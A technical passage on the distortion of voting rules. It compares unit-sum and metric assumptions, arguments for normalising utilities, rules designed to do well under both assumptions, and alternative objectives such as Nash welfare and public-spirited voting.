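The best voting rules under one assumption can be very bad under the other. Among deterministic rules, Plurality has the lowest order of distortion under unit-sum utilities, but its metric distortion grows with the number of alternatives. Plurality Veto has the lowest possible metric distortion, 3, but can elect an alternative with almost no unit-sum welfare. Anyone choosing a rule therefore needs either a reason to trust one assumption or a rule that works under both.

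### Reasons to normalise

Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects seven reasons for normalising, several of which concern what a group should maximise. A sum of raw utilities changes if one person's numbers are all multiplied by ten, even though that person's preferences stay the same, and normalising removes this dependence on scale. It also gives each voter the same total to divide among the alternatives, which Aziz compares to each voter having one vote. In some settings, a utility may be the probability that an agent likes an option, which cannot exceed 1.

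Another reason to normalise is to limit strategic misreporting. If a mechanism asked people for numbers and maximised the sum, someone could get every item by reporting a higher value than anyone else for each one. Normalising the reports prevents this, but a voter with utilities 1, 0.9 and 0 can still help their favourite by reporting 1, 0 and 0.

Aziz also admits a more self-serving motive for normalising, since researchers can prove few useful bounds without it. But bounds on normalised welfare also imply a guarantee that does not require a common scale. An outcome is α-Pareto optimal if no other outcome would give every agent at least 1/α times as much utility, and some agent more than that. Any outcome with at least a share α of the best normalised welfare is α-Pareto optimal, because an alternative that improved everyone's utility by that much would have more than 1/α times its normalised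 welfare. Rescaling one agent's utilities does not change the factor by which that agent gains, so the property also holds for the original utilities. With 100 alternatives, for example, the Stable Lottery Rule loses at most a factor of 20 in normalised welfare, so no other lottery could multiply every voter's expected utility by more than 20.

This guarantee is weak when people disagree. In the housing example, the 10% of residents who rent have far more at stake than the homeowners. But accepting and rejecting the proposal are both fully Pareto optimal, because each is the best outcome for someone.

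### Normalisation as an objective

Gkatzelis and colleagues point out that assuming unit-sum utilities is equivalent to allowing any utilities and maximising normalised welfare, because dividing a voter's utilities by their total leaves the voter's ranking unchanged. A unit-sum bound therefore still holds for normalised welfare when voters have unequal stakes, but it is then unclear whether normalised welfare is worth maximising.

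In the housing example, normalising changes a renter's utilities for acceptance and rejection from 100 and 0 to 1 and 0, and leaves a homeowner's at 0 and 1. For every hundred residents, acceptance now has welfare 10 and rejection 90. Rejection becomes the best outcome, so the majority vote loses no welfare by this measure.

Among such objectives, relative utilitarianism has the best-developed defence. It scales each person's utilities to run from 0 for their least favourite option to 1 for their favourite, then adds them up. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved that it is the only method satisfying a weakened version of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for collective decisions. Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives lets a group's preference between x and y depend only on how its members compare x and y. The main change in the weakened version is that the group's preference may also depend on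 the intensity of its members' preferences.

Karni and Weymark (2024) give a shorter argument in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*. They begin with a theorem by John Harsanyi. If individuals and society all follow expected utility theory, and society prefers whatever everyone prefers, then society must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights.

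To compare people, Karni and Weymark measure strength of preference in probabilities. If someone is indifferent between getting b for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of their favourite and a 30% chance of their least favourite, b has utility 0.7 for them. Suppose two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between two lotteries, and everyone else is indifferent. Karni and Weymark's impartiality axiom requires society to be indifferent too. If each preference has strength δ and the two people have weights w₁ and w₂, then w₁δ − w₂δ = 0, so the weights are equal. Applying this to every pair of people gives relative utilitarianism.

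The impartiality axiom relies on a moral judgement about how to compare people. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their measure treats people as if they had equal capacities for well-being, even if they do not.

### The copied alternative

These arguments support unit-range utilities with the least favourite at 0, but not unit-sum utilities, which researchers use more often. Amartya Sen's 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* raises a related objection: scaling to a fixed sum looks as fair as scaling from 0 to 1, so an appeal to fairness cannot decide between them. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* quotes this objection and discusses several other scales, such as one that gives everyone's utilities the same variance.

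A simple example shows how the two scales differ. Three voters value only b and two value only a, so b wins 3 to 2. We then add b′, an exact copy of b.

| | Total for a | Total for b | Total for b′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the copy, either scale | 2 | 3 | – |
| After the copy, unit-sum | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| After the copy, 0 to 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Under unit-sum, b's supporters must divide their total utility of 1 between two identical alternatives, so a now has the highest welfare, even though nobody's preferences have changed or become less strong. Someone who controls the list of alternatives could therefore change which one counts as best by listing the same proposal twice.

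Scaling from 0 to 1 avoids this problem. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* compares five scaling methods and finds that only this one is unaffected by copies. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, use a more general form of this property as one of their axioms. Under that axiom, an option that everyone regards as equivalent to some lottery over the others must not affect how much weight each person has.

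Adding other options can still change the result when utilities are scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose the new option is c, which b's three supporters consider terrible. Their utilities become 1 for b, 0.9 for a and 0 for c. The two supporters of a consider c exactly as bad as b, so they still give 1 to a and 0 to b, and they give 0 to c. The total is now 4.7 for a and 3 for b, so adding c puts a ahead of b even though every voter gives c utility 0.

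This dependence is easier to defend because c, unlike a copy, shows that b's supporters see little difference between a and b compared with how much they dislike c. *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives under the Lens of Pairwise Distortion* (Delemazure, Lang and Pierczyński, 2024) gives a similar example with rankings. In an election with 102 alternatives, 51% of voters rank x first and y second, while 49% rank y first and x last. A majority prefers x to y, but the 100 alternatives between y and x on the other ballots suggest that the minority cares more. The Borda count uses this information and ranks y above x.

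The inference still assumes that the difference between best and worst matters equally to everyone. If c would ruin b's supporters but only annoy a's supporters, even a tenth of the range for b's supporters could be more than the whole range for a's supporters.

### The lost stakes

Flanigan and colleagues object that assuming unit-sum utilities rules out the case that makes rankings risky, where a minority has much more at stake than the majority. They see no reason to expect this case to be rare, and they doubt that a simple intervention could prevent it, because people's stakes depend on circumstances that are hard to change.

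Karni and Weymark consider a version of this objection: if there were an objective measure of well-being, relative utilitarianism would generally not maximise it. They reply that maximising it might not be desirable, since this would favour people with a greater capacity for well-being. The reply is less convincing in the housing example. Even if renters and homeowners have the same capacity for well-being, the renters have more at stake, since they could lose their homes and the homeowners could not.

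Another reply is to normalise over a lifetime of decisions instead of within each one. On a scale from the worst to the best outcome a person could face in any decision, losing a home might cost a renter 0.5 and a taller building might cost a homeowner 0.005. For every hundred residents, acceptance is worth 5 and rejection 0.45, so acceptance is again about 11 times better. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* favours this broad form of scaling, partly because scaling within each decision can produce cycles. With two options, 0-to-1 scaling within each decision is the same as majority voting, so three voters with the rankings a ≻ b ≻ c, b ≻ c ≻ a and c ≻ a ≻ b would choose a over b, b over c, and c over a.

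Broad scaling answers the objection about stakes better than other forms of normalisation because it keeps the differences in stakes, but it loses the distortion bounds that made normalisation attractive. Those bounds need each voter's utilities to have a fixed total or maximum within the election itself. On the broad scale, a voter's utilities for everything on one ballot may be close to zero, as they may be with arbitrary utilities.

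### Reasons to use a metric, and where it fails

The metric assumption avoids the problem of copies, since a copy of an alternative occupies the same point as the original and leaves every other distance unchanged. Its main examples come from settings where distance has a clear meaning. Residents choosing the site of a public facility may want it close to home. In politics, each issue can be a dimension, and voters may prefer candidates whose positions are closer to their own.

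Even if such a spatial model predicted every vote correctly, it would show only that voters rank nearer candidates higher, not that costs are distances. The ballots could be the same if costs were squared distances, or if some voters cared more than others about the same distance, but the guarantee of 3 would then no longer hold.

The guarantee holds for all metrics at once, but this is a defence only if the costs fit some metric. Gkatzelis and colleagues give reasons why they might not.

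Differences in trust can produce costs that fit no metric. Suppose two candidates, a and b, have identical programmes, and two voters agree with every word. Voter 1 trusts both and has cost 0 for each. Voter 2 distrusts b and has cost 0 for a and 1 for b. In a metric, voter 1's costs would put a and b at the same point, so voter 2's costs for them would have to be equal. Making trust an extra dimension does not help, since a and b would have to be at the same point in that dimension too. The costs would fit a metric if voter 1 had a cost of at least 1/2 for each candidate. The metric assumption therefore rules out elections in which one person is entirely happy with either candidate while another cares who wins.

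Travel costs that rise faster than distance also break the assumption, but costs that rise more slowly do not. Square roots of distances, for example, still satisfy the triangle inequality, because √(x + y) is never more than √x + √y.

### What data can show

Rankings alone cannot refute either assumption. Every ranking fits some unit-sum utilities, and every set of rankings fits a metric in which all distances between voters and alternatives are between 1 and 3. Some sets of rankings can refute narrower spatial models, such as one that places voters and alternatives on a line. In that model, only the leftmost or rightmost alternative can be farthest from a voter, so if there are no ties, it cannot fit the three circular rankings above, in which each alternative comes last once.

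Numerical ratings may not settle the question either. Suppose people rate bars from 1 to 5. Dividing each person's ratings by their total gives unit-sum utilities. Turning a rating r into a cost of 1 + (5 − r)/2 puts every cost between 1 and 3, so these costs always fit a metric. Costs of 5 − r are simpler but may not fit one. If one person gives two bars a 5 and another gives them a 5 and a 1, the first person has cost 0 for both bars, which puts the bars at the same point, but the second has costs of 0 and 4. Whether the ratings fit a metric therefore depends on the conversion, and we cannot tell from the ratings which conversion is right.

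Costs with a natural zero, such as travel times, can show that the metric assumption is false even if nobody knows how much each person minds an hour of travel. In the following costs, each row may have its own unit.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Voter 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 10 |

Let s₁ and s₂ convert the two rows to a common unit. In a metric, the difference between one voter's distances to two alternatives cannot exceed the sum of another voter's distances to them. For a and b this requires 10s₁ ≤ 1.1s₂, and for c and d it requires 10s₂ ≤ 1.1s₁. No positive s₁ and s₂ satisfy both.

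Delemazure and colleagues used real ratings to measure typical losses, not to test whether either assumption holds. They treated 95 people's ratings of 16 bars, on a scale from 1 to 5, as utilities without normalising them. When random groups of people chose between two random bars by majority vote, the average distortion was very close to 1. The highest average in any of their two-option experiments was about 1.11, for two voters with random unit-sum utilities. With more alternatives on the ballot, rules based on Borda and Copeland scores became better at identifying the better of two bars, while a rule based on first places became worse.

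The ratings suggest that ordinary disagreements about bars cause little loss. They are weaker evidence about decisions like the housing vote, because a five-point scale limits how much people can show is at stake. Nobody can rate one bar more than five times as highly as another, however much they prefer it.

### Rules for both settings

Since neither theory nor data settles the choice, Gkatzelis and colleagues looked for rules with good guarantees under both assumptions. The table compares their two rules with earlier ones. The parameter ε is a small positive number that the designer chooses in advance.

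| Rule | Metric distortion | Unit-sum distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 2m − 1 | order m² |
| Copeland | at most 5 | infinite |
| Plurality Veto | 3 | at least order n/m |
| **Pruned Plurality Veto** | at most 9 + ε | order m²/ε |
| Random Dictatorship | below 3 | order m^1.5 |
| Harmonic rule | infinite | order √(m log m) |
| Stable Lottery Rule | infinite | order √m |
| **Truncated Harmonic** | at most 3 + ε | order (√m log m)/ε |

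The harmonic rule and the Stable Lottery Rule can do arbitrarily badly under the metric assumption because they give every alternative a positive probability of winning. Suppose all voters rank x last out of ten alternatives. Both rules pick an alternative uniformly at random half the time, so they elect x with probability at least 5%. If x is a million times as far from the voters as the best alternative, the expected total distance is at least 50,000 times the lowest possible.

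Random Dictatorship never elects an alternative that nobody ranks first. This protects it under the metric assumption, but can lose welfare without that assumption. Suppose there are 100 alternatives. A tenth of the voters have utility 1/2 for their favourite and 1/2 for x, which they all rank second. Their favourites are spread evenly over 33 alternatives. The other voters' favourites are spread evenly over another 33. After their favourite, these voters all rank the 33 remaining alternatives other than x, and they have utility 1/34 for each of their top 34. The average utility per voter is 0.05 for x but about 0.0009 for Random Dictatorship, which is lower by a factor of 57. Choosing an alternative uniformly at random would lose only a factor of 5.

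### Pruned Plurality Veto

Plurality Veto is weak under unit-sum utilities because its winner may have very few first places. Pruned Plurality Veto first removes such alternatives. With ε = 1, it works as follows.

1. Count first places and remove every alternative with fewer than n/(7m). With 700 voters and ten alternatives, the minimum is 10.
2. Delete the removed alternatives from all ballots, so a voter whose favourite has gone now ranks another alternative first.
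3. Run Plurality Veto on the shortened ballots.

At least one alternative always survives, because the average number of first places is n/m. The winner has at least n/(7m) original first places, a seventh of the minimum for a Plurality winner. The argument that bounds Plurality's distortion by m² under unit-sum utilities and m under unit-range utilities therefore gives bounds of 7m² and 7m here.

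The difficulty is that the pruning may remove the alternative o with the lowest total distance. Let D be the distance from o to the nearest survivor. At most a seventh of the voters lose their favourite, because the rule removes fewer than m alternatives with fewer than n/(7m) first places each. Each of the other voters has a favourite at least D from o and likes it at least as much as o, so the voter is at least D/2 from o. The total cost of o is therefore at least (6/7) · nD/2 = 3nD/7. Moving from o to the nearest survivor adds at most nD, so

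$$\mathrm{SC}(\text{nearest survivor})\ \le\ \mathrm{SC}(o)+nD\ \le\ \Big(1+\frac73\Big)\mathrm{SC}(o)=\frac{10}{3}\,\mathrm{SC}(o).$$

Plurality Veto loses at most another factor of 3, so the metric distortion is at most 10. A smaller ε lowers this bound towards 9 but lets alternatives with fewer first-place votes remain, which raises the unit-sum bound.

| | Metric, m = 10 | Unit-sum, m = 10 | Metric, m = 100 | Unit-sum, m = 100 |
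|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 19 | 51 | 199 | 5,001 |
| Pruned Plurality Veto, ε = 1 | 10 | 700 | 10 | 70,000 |

With ten alternatives, Plurality may be a more sensible compromise than pruning. Its unit-sum guarantee is much better, and its metric guarantee is worse by a factor of less than two. The case for pruning is stronger when there are many more alternatives, because Plurality's metric distortion then becomes very high.

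No deterministic rule can have the best guarantee in both settings. Gkatzelis and colleagues proved that if a rule's unit-sum distortion grows more slowly than m^2.5, its metric distortion must be above 3. Their lower bound is slightly above 3, so the best metric distortion for a rule with unit-sum distortion of order m² could be anywhere from that bound to 9.

### Truncated Harmonic

A designer might try to combine two rules by flipping a coin. Suppose rule 1 has metric distortion M₁ and unit-sum distortion U₁, rule 2 has M₂ and U₂, and the mixture uses rule 1 with probability β. Gkatzelis and colleagues show that the mixture guarantees

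$$\text{metric: }\ \beta M_1+(1-\beta)M_2,\qquad \text{unit-sum: }\ \frac{1}{\beta/U_1+(1-\beta)/U_2}.$$

If U₁ is infinite, the mixture's unit-sum distortion is still at most U₂/(1 − β), because it achieves rule 2's welfare with probability 1 − β. If M₂ is infinite, the metric bound is infinite too. Mixing Plurality Veto with the harmonic rule therefore gives a finite bound on unit-sum distortion but not on metric distortion.

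Truncated Harmonic solves this by never electing an alternative that the drawn voter likes less than Plurality Veto's winner. It has three steps:

1. Find the Plurality Veto winner, w.
2. Draw one voter at random.
3. Elect each alternative that this voter prefers to w with probability ε/(6H_m k), where k is its position on the ballot and H_m = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. Otherwise, elect w.

In the earlier election with five voters, two rank a ≻ b ≻ c, one ranks b ≻ c ≻ a and two rank c ≻ b ≻ a. Plurality Veto elects b. With ε = 1 and three alternatives, if the rule draws a voter who ranks a or c first, it elects that voter's first choice with probability 1/11 and b with probability 10/11. Overall, it elects a and c with probability 2/55 each and b with probability 51/55.

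The metric bound holds because voters who pull the outcome away from w are themselves far from w. If voter i prefers y to w, the triangle inequality gives d(w, y) ≤ 2d(i, w). Electing y instead of w adds at most n · d(w, y), or 2n · d(i, w), to the total cost. After drawing voter i, the rule leaves w with probability at most ε/6. Averaging over the n voters, the expected extra cost is at most

$$\frac1n\sum_i \frac{\varepsilon}{6}\cdot 2n\,d(i,w)=\frac{\varepsilon}{3}\,\mathrm{SC}(w).$$

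Since w costs at most three times the optimum, the rule's distortion is at most 3(1 + ε/3) = 3 + ε.

For unit-sum utilities, the proof combines two bounds, as with the original harmonic rule. Let s be the best alternative's average utility per voter. If most utility goes to alternatives that voters rank below w, then w has substantial welfare, since each voter values it at least as much as anything they rank below it. If most utility goes to alternatives ranked above w, the harmonic part of the rule can elect them. In either case, the loss is at most 6mH_m s/ε. The loss is also at most 12H_m/(εs), because voters who prefer w to the best alternative get at least as much utility from w, while the others help to elect the best alternative. The smaller of the two bounds is at most about 8.5√m · H_m/ε.

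This growth rate is close to the best possible, but the constant is large. With 100 alternatives and ε = 1, the formula gives about 440, while a uniform lottery guarantees a distortion of at most 100. The formula gives less than m only with several thousand alternatives. The rule may do much better than its proven bound, but its unit-sum guarantee is not yet useful for an ordinary election.

Gkatzelis and colleagues describe their rules as a safety net for cases in which the metric assumption fails. The rules protect normalised welfare, but neither limits the loss in the housing vote when the renters' raw utilities count in full.

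In matching, Random Serial Dictatorship already combines the best order of distortion under normalised values with a metric distortion of at most n.

### When voters rank only their top t

Many elections ask voters for only their first few choices. Gkatzelis and colleagues proved that it may then be impossible to achieve near-optimal guarantees in both settings at once, even though each is possible separately. The table gives the orders of growth of the distortion when each voter ranks their top t alternatives.

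| Rules | Best metric distortion alone | Best unit-sum distortion alone | Limit on combining them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | m/t | m² | Finite unit-sum distortion requires metric distortion of order m − t + 1 |
| Randomised | constant | the larger of m/t and √m | Constant metric distortion requires unit-sum distortion of at least the larger of (m/t)^1.5 and √m |

Suppose a deterministic rule must choose among 100 alternatives when voters rank only their top 50. 51 alternatives each get 1/51 of the first places, and all voters rank the other 49 in positions 2 to 50. Under unit-sum utilities, electing one of the 49 risks infinite distortion, because voters may value only their favourites. The rule therefore has to elect one of the 51 favourites, x, which only 1/51 of the voters rank at all. In the worst case under the metric assumption, these voters are halfway between x and a single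 point where all the other voters and alternatives are located. The voters' total distance to x is then 101 times their total distance to the optimal alternative.

Without the unit-sum requirement, a rule can keep the metric distortion below 6m/t + 1, or 13 in this example. With full rankings, Pruned Plurality Veto achieves a metric distortion of 10 in every election, including this one. The missing half of each ballot matters because it would show which of the 51 favourites the other voters find acceptable.

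A matching rule achieves metric distortion of order m − t + 1 and unit-sum distortion of order m². If voters rank at most half of the alternatives, this rule is Plurality.

For lotteries, the metric and unit-sum assumptions conflict over alternatives that no voter lists. Such an alternative might be last on every complete ballot and extremely far away, so a rule with finite metric distortion must never elect it. But it might also be every voter's next choice after those listed, and many voters might value it as highly as their favourite. With m = 10,000 alternatives and t = 100 listed by each voter, the best unit-sum distortion is of order 100 if metric distortion is ignored, but at least of order 1,000 if metric distortion must stay constant. This lower bound no longer implies a conflict once t reaches order m^(2/3).

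Two known lotteries balance metric and unit-sum distortion differently. Random Dictatorship uses only each voter's favourite and has constant metric distortion, but its unit-sum distortion is of order m^1.5. A version of Truncated Harmonic for top-t ballots reduces the unit-sum distortion to order (m^1.5 log t)/t, but raises the metric distortion to order m/t. Choosing between the two with a weighted coin gives intermediate guarantees. Gkatzelis and colleagues leave open whether any rule can combine constant metric distortion with unit-sum distortion of order (m/t)^1.5.

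## Can distortion be bounded with neither assumption?

With arbitrary utilities, no rule based on rankings can guarantee more than 1/m of the highest total welfare. A better guarantee from the same ballots can come from judging outcomes by something other than total welfare, or from assuming something about how voters arrive at their rankings.

### Nash welfare

Total welfare adds up the voters' utilities, so a voter with large numbers can outweigh everyone else. Nash welfare multiplies them instead. For a lottery x over the alternatives, it is

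$$\mathrm{NW}(x,u)=\Big(\prod_{i} u_i(x)\Big)^{1/n}.$$

If we multiply each voter i's utilities by a positive number s_i, the Nash welfare of every lottery changes by the same factor, (s₁s₂…s_n)^(1/n). This factor cancels in the ratio of the best lottery's Nash welfare to the chosen lottery's. As Ebadian and colleagues point out, every rule therefore has the same distortion for Nash welfare whether utilities are arbitrary, unit-sum or unit-range.

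In the housing example, where the 10% of residents who rent have 100 at stake and the rest have 1, a lottery that accepts the proposal with probability p has Nash welfare (100p)^0.1 · (1 − p)^0.9, which is highest at p = 0.1. Maximising Nash welfare gives each group's preferred outcome a probability equal to the group's share of the population, so the best p would still be 0.1 if the renters had 1,000 at stake, or 1. Per hundred residents, this lottery has an expected total welfare of 181, compared with 1,000 for accepting the proposal.

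So the objective avoids the problem of unknown stakes by ignoring them. It replaces the assumption about utilities with a value judgement that doubling one person's utility is as good as doubling anyone else's. The result also still depends on where the zero point is set. If homeowners had utility 1 for acceptance and 2 for rejection, instead of 0 and 1, the best p would double to 0.2, even though they would have just as much at stake.

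### Proportional fairness

A closely related measure is proportional fairness, which Ebadian and colleagues adapted from research on communication networks:

$$\mathrm{PF}(x,u)=\max_a\ \frac1n\sum_i\frac{u_i(a)}{u_i(x)}.$$

This is the largest average factor by which switching to another outcome could multiply the voters' utilities. Lower is better, and the lottery with the highest Nash welfare has the minimum value, 1. In the housing example, switching from that lottery to certain acceptance multiplies the renters' utility by 10 and reduces the homeowners' to 0, for an average of 1. Certain rejection has an infinite value on this measure because it leaves the renters with nothing.

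A lottery with proportional fairness α has Nash welfare within a factor of α of the best, because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. It also protects groups when the lottery represents the division of a budget. If a group with a share s of the voters takes the same share of the money and spends it as it likes, it cannot multiply every member's utility by more than α. Otherwise, spending the whole budget in the same proportions would multiply each member's utility by more than α/s, and the average multiple over all voters would exceed α.

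A rule that sees only rankings has to prepare for the worst utilities. Let Pᵢ(a) be the lottery's total probability of electing a or something voter i ranks above a. The voter values all of these at least as much as a, so uᵢ(a)/uᵢ(x) is at most 1/Pᵢ(a). The ratio reaches this limit if the voter has utility 1 for everything down to a and 0 for the rest. The worst case is therefore

$$\max_a\ \frac1n\sum_i\frac1{P_i(a)}.$$

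For a coin flip in the evenly split election, this is 1.5, because half the voters contribute 2 each and the other half contribute 1 each. The corresponding loss in Nash welfare is a factor of √2.

Ebadian and colleagues proved that every election has a lottery for which this worst case is at most 2(1 + ln 2m). Their proof treats the problem as a game in which one player chooses the lottery x and an opponent chooses the alternative a. By the minimax theorem, it is enough to find a good reply to any lottery z from which the opponent might draw a. The reply mixes z equally with the uniform lottery. Consider one voter's ranking from the top down, and let T_j be the reply's total probability for the first j alternatives, with T₀ = 0. The opponent draws the jth alternative with probability at most 2(T_j − T_{j−1}), so the voter's expected contribution is at most

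$$2\sum_{j=1}^m\frac{T_j-T_{j-1}}{T_j}\ \le\ 2\Big(1+\ln\frac{T_m}{T_1}\Big)\ \le\ 2(1+\ln 2m).$$

The last step holds because T_m is 1 and the uniform half makes T₁ at least 1/(2m). 1/T_j is large only near the top of the ranking, where little probability has accumulated, and the opponent rarely draws those alternatives.

With 100 alternatives the bound is about 12.6, and with a million it is about 31. No rule can guarantee distortion below ½ log₂ m with m alternatives, so the bound's order of growth is the best possible. A small version of the example behind this lower bound has eight voters and fifteen alternatives. Each voter has a different first choice. The voters are split into four pairs that each share a second choice, and into two halves that each share a third choice. All eight have the same fourth choice. The rankings don't show how far down each ballot the valuable alternatives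 extend, so a lottery has to divide its probability among the four levels. Adding a level roughly doubles the number of alternatives.

For the three voters with the rankings a ≻ b ≻ c, b ≻ a ≻ c and a ≻ c ≻ b, the best lottery elects a with probability 2 − √2 (about 0.59) and has a worst case of about 1.47. This lottery does not depend on the normalisation, unlike the best lottery for total welfare.

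Requiring truthfulness worsens the guarantee much more here than it did for total welfare under unit-sum utilities. No truthful rule can guarantee proportional fairness below order √m, and the harmonic rule achieves order √(m log m).

### Counting ranks instead of utility

Bhalgat and colleagues avoided utilities by using the ordinal welfare factor. A mechanism has factor β if, for any other outcome, at least a share β of the agents prefer the mechanism's outcome. Maximal lotteries always achieve a factor of at least a half on average. But the factor doesn't measure how much anyone gains. In the housing example, rejecting the proposal has a factor of 0.9 but yields only one eleventh of the best possible total welfare.

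In *Welfare Maximization and Truthfulness in Mechanism Design with Ordinal Preferences*, Chakrabarty and Swamy (2013) proposed a measure more closely connected to utility. Let N_r(x) be the number of agents who rank outcome x among their top r. An outcome x is an α-rank approximation if, for every r, N_r(x) is at least 1/α times the maximum of N_r over all outcomes.

This property bounds true welfare if utilities are homogeneous, meaning that everyone's kth choice has the same value v_k. The welfare of x is then

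$$\mathrm{SW}(x)=\sum_{r=1}^m (v_r-v_{r+1})\,N_r(x),\qquad v_{m+1}=0.$$

The differences v_r − v_{r+1} are nonnegative and each N_r(x) is within a factor of α of its maximum, so the total is also within a factor of α of its maximum. The mechanism does not need the values v_k as input, so an α-rank approximation is within a factor of α of the highest score under every positional scoring rule at once.

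In one-sided matching, a deterministic mechanism can achieve α = 2 by handing out first choices until no unmatched agent's first choice is free, then second choices, and so on. After round r, no unmatched agent has a free item in their top r. So if we compare the result with the matching that gives the most agents a top-r item, each top-r pair in that matching shares an agent or an item with a pair the mechanism has already made. Each pair already made can overlap with at most two of those top-r pairs, which gives the factor of 2. Random Serial Dictatorship does much worse, with α of at least order √n. For elections and other general decisions, Chakrabarty and Swamy obtain a randomised guarantee of order log n.

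Homogeneity is a stronger assumption than normalisation. It rules out a case that unit-sum utilities allow, in which one voter is nearly indifferent while another with the same ranking cares only about the favourite. With two alternatives, homogeneity means that everyone has equal stakes, so the majority's choice always maximises total utility.

### Voters who care about everyone

Flanigan and colleagues keep total welfare as the objective and allow arbitrary utilities, but change what voters' rankings mean. They call voters public-spirited if they consider everyone's interests as well as their own. Voter i ranks the alternatives by

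$$(1-\gamma_i)\,u_i(a)+\gamma_i\,\frac{\mathrm{SW}(a)}{n},$$

where γᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the voter gives to the average utility of all voters. The ordinary model has γᵢ = 0.

Suppose voter 1 has utility 1 for a and 0 for b, while voter 2 has utility 0 for a and 100 for b. If both are selfish, they rank different alternatives first, and breaking the tie in favour of a loses a factor of 100. If γ = 0.1, voter 1's score is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95 for a and 5 for b, so both voters rank b first. Voter 1 could rank a first only if voter 2's utility for b were at most 19, so the loss cannot exceed a factor of 19.

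The general argument is just as short. Suppose a share q of the voters rank a above b, and everyone's weight is at least γ. A voter who ranks a above b must have

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,u_i(a)+\frac{\mathrm{SW}(a)}{n}\ \ge\ \frac{\mathrm{SW}(b)}{n}.$$

Adding this up over the qn voters, whose total utility for a is at most SW(a), gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{SW}(b)}{\mathrm{SW}(a)}\ \le\ \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma q}+1.$$

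This plays the same role as the bound of 2/q − 1 for metric costs and favours the same kind of rule. A Copeland winner beats either the optimum or an alternative that beats the optimum, so its distortion is at most (2z + 1)² for any number of alternatives, where z = (1 − γ)/γ. With m alternatives, a Plurality winner may have only 1/m of the votes, which gives a bound of mz + 1. Both bounds are exact when all voters have the same γ.

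| Lowest weight γ | Copeland | Plurality, m = 10 | Plurality, m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 361 | 91 | 901 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 11 | 101 |
| 0.8 | 2.25 | 3.5 | 26 |

Copeland has a smaller distortion bound than Plurality only when m is more than 4/γ, so Plurality is safer when voters are only slightly public-spirited and there are few alternatives. Borda's distortion also grows in proportion to m, and the distortion of every positional scoring rule grows at least as fast as √m.

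In the housing vote, a weight of 0.1 is just enough for homeowners to accept the proposal. Acceptance has an average utility of 10, and homeowners give it a score of 1, compared with 0.99 for rejection. If the renters had more at stake, acceptance would be more likely, because the average that homeowners take into account would be higher.

An assumption that voters care about total welfare and can estimate it replaces the restriction on utilities. Voters still have to compare stakes between people, but they do so before they fill in their ballots. Flanigan and colleagues argue that people could see it as undemocratic for the organiser of the election to estimate welfare and choose the best alternative directly, since voters should decide how much weight the common good deserves. They suggest encouraging public spirit through organised deliberation, and cite experiments in which deliberation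 increased it.

The voters' estimates need not be exact, because the bounds worsen gradually as errors grow. Some voters may also be entirely selfish. Under Copeland, up to half of all voters can be, which worsens the bound by a constant factor. If all voters have the same γ, raising it never increases a rule's worst-case distortion. In a particular election, however, more public spirit can lead to a worse winner. Such elections exist for every rule, apart from dictatorships, that always elects a candidate whom all voters rank first.

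### Utilities drawn at random

When utilities are drawn independently at random, the points in Boutilier and colleagues' best rule depend on the distribution. In *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation*, Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues (2023) looked for a rule that works even when the distribution is unknown. Their guarantees are averages over utilities, but they hold for every set of rankings.

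Under binomial voting, kth place on a ballot earns

$$\sum_{\ell=k}^{m}\binom m\ell$$

points. With five alternatives, the points are 31, 26, 16, 6 and 1. They are proportional to the probability that at least k of m fair coin flips come up heads. For a continuous distribution, each utility is above the median with probability 1/2, so this is also the probability that a voter's kth choice is above the median. The rule therefore elects the alternative that the most voters can be expected to value above the median.

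Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1, with median ν. On average over all alternatives, half of the voters value an alternative at ν or more. The binomial winner does at least as well as this average, so its expected welfare is at least νn/2. No alternative can have welfare above n, so the rule achieves at least ν/2 of the highest expected welfare, or a quarter of it when the median is 0.5.

An alternative chosen uniformly at random also meets this guarantee, because its expected utility per voter is the mean of the distribution, which is at least ν/2. Binomial voting may do much better in practice, but the bound doesn't show that the ballots helped. The bound is also close to zero if most utilities are, and Gonczarowski and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee a fixed share of the best expected welfare for every distribution. A version of the rule that uses the distribution's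 three quartiles improves the guarantee to a quarter of their sum, which is 0.375 if utilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

With two alternatives, majority voting has the highest expected welfare for every distribution. Gonczarowski and colleagues say their main limitation is assuming independent draws, because some alternatives are better than others for almost everyone, and a voter who likes one Republican candidate will probably like another.

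### Noisy comparisons

A voter who barely prefers a to b may not choose a every time. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice in economics and machine learning, makes this precise. A voter with utilities between 0 and 1 prefers a to b with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u(a)-u(b))}}.$$

The parameter β measures how accurately choices reflect utilities. For β = 5, a voter with utilities 1 and 0 for two alternatives chooses the better one 99.3% of the time. If the utilities differ by only 0.01, the voter does so 50.1% of the time for β = 0.5 and 51.2% for β = 5, which is close to chance.

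Across a large population, these frequencies show how strongly people feel. In the housing example, scaled from 0 to 1, renters have utility 1 for acceptance and homeowners have utility 0.01 for rejection. For β = 5, about 99% of renters and 49% of homeowners vote to accept, and the proposal wins with 54% of the vote. For β = 50, the homeowners notice their small preference more often, so only 38% of them vote to accept and the proposal loses. More accurate voters produce the worse result here because their votes carry less information about intensity.

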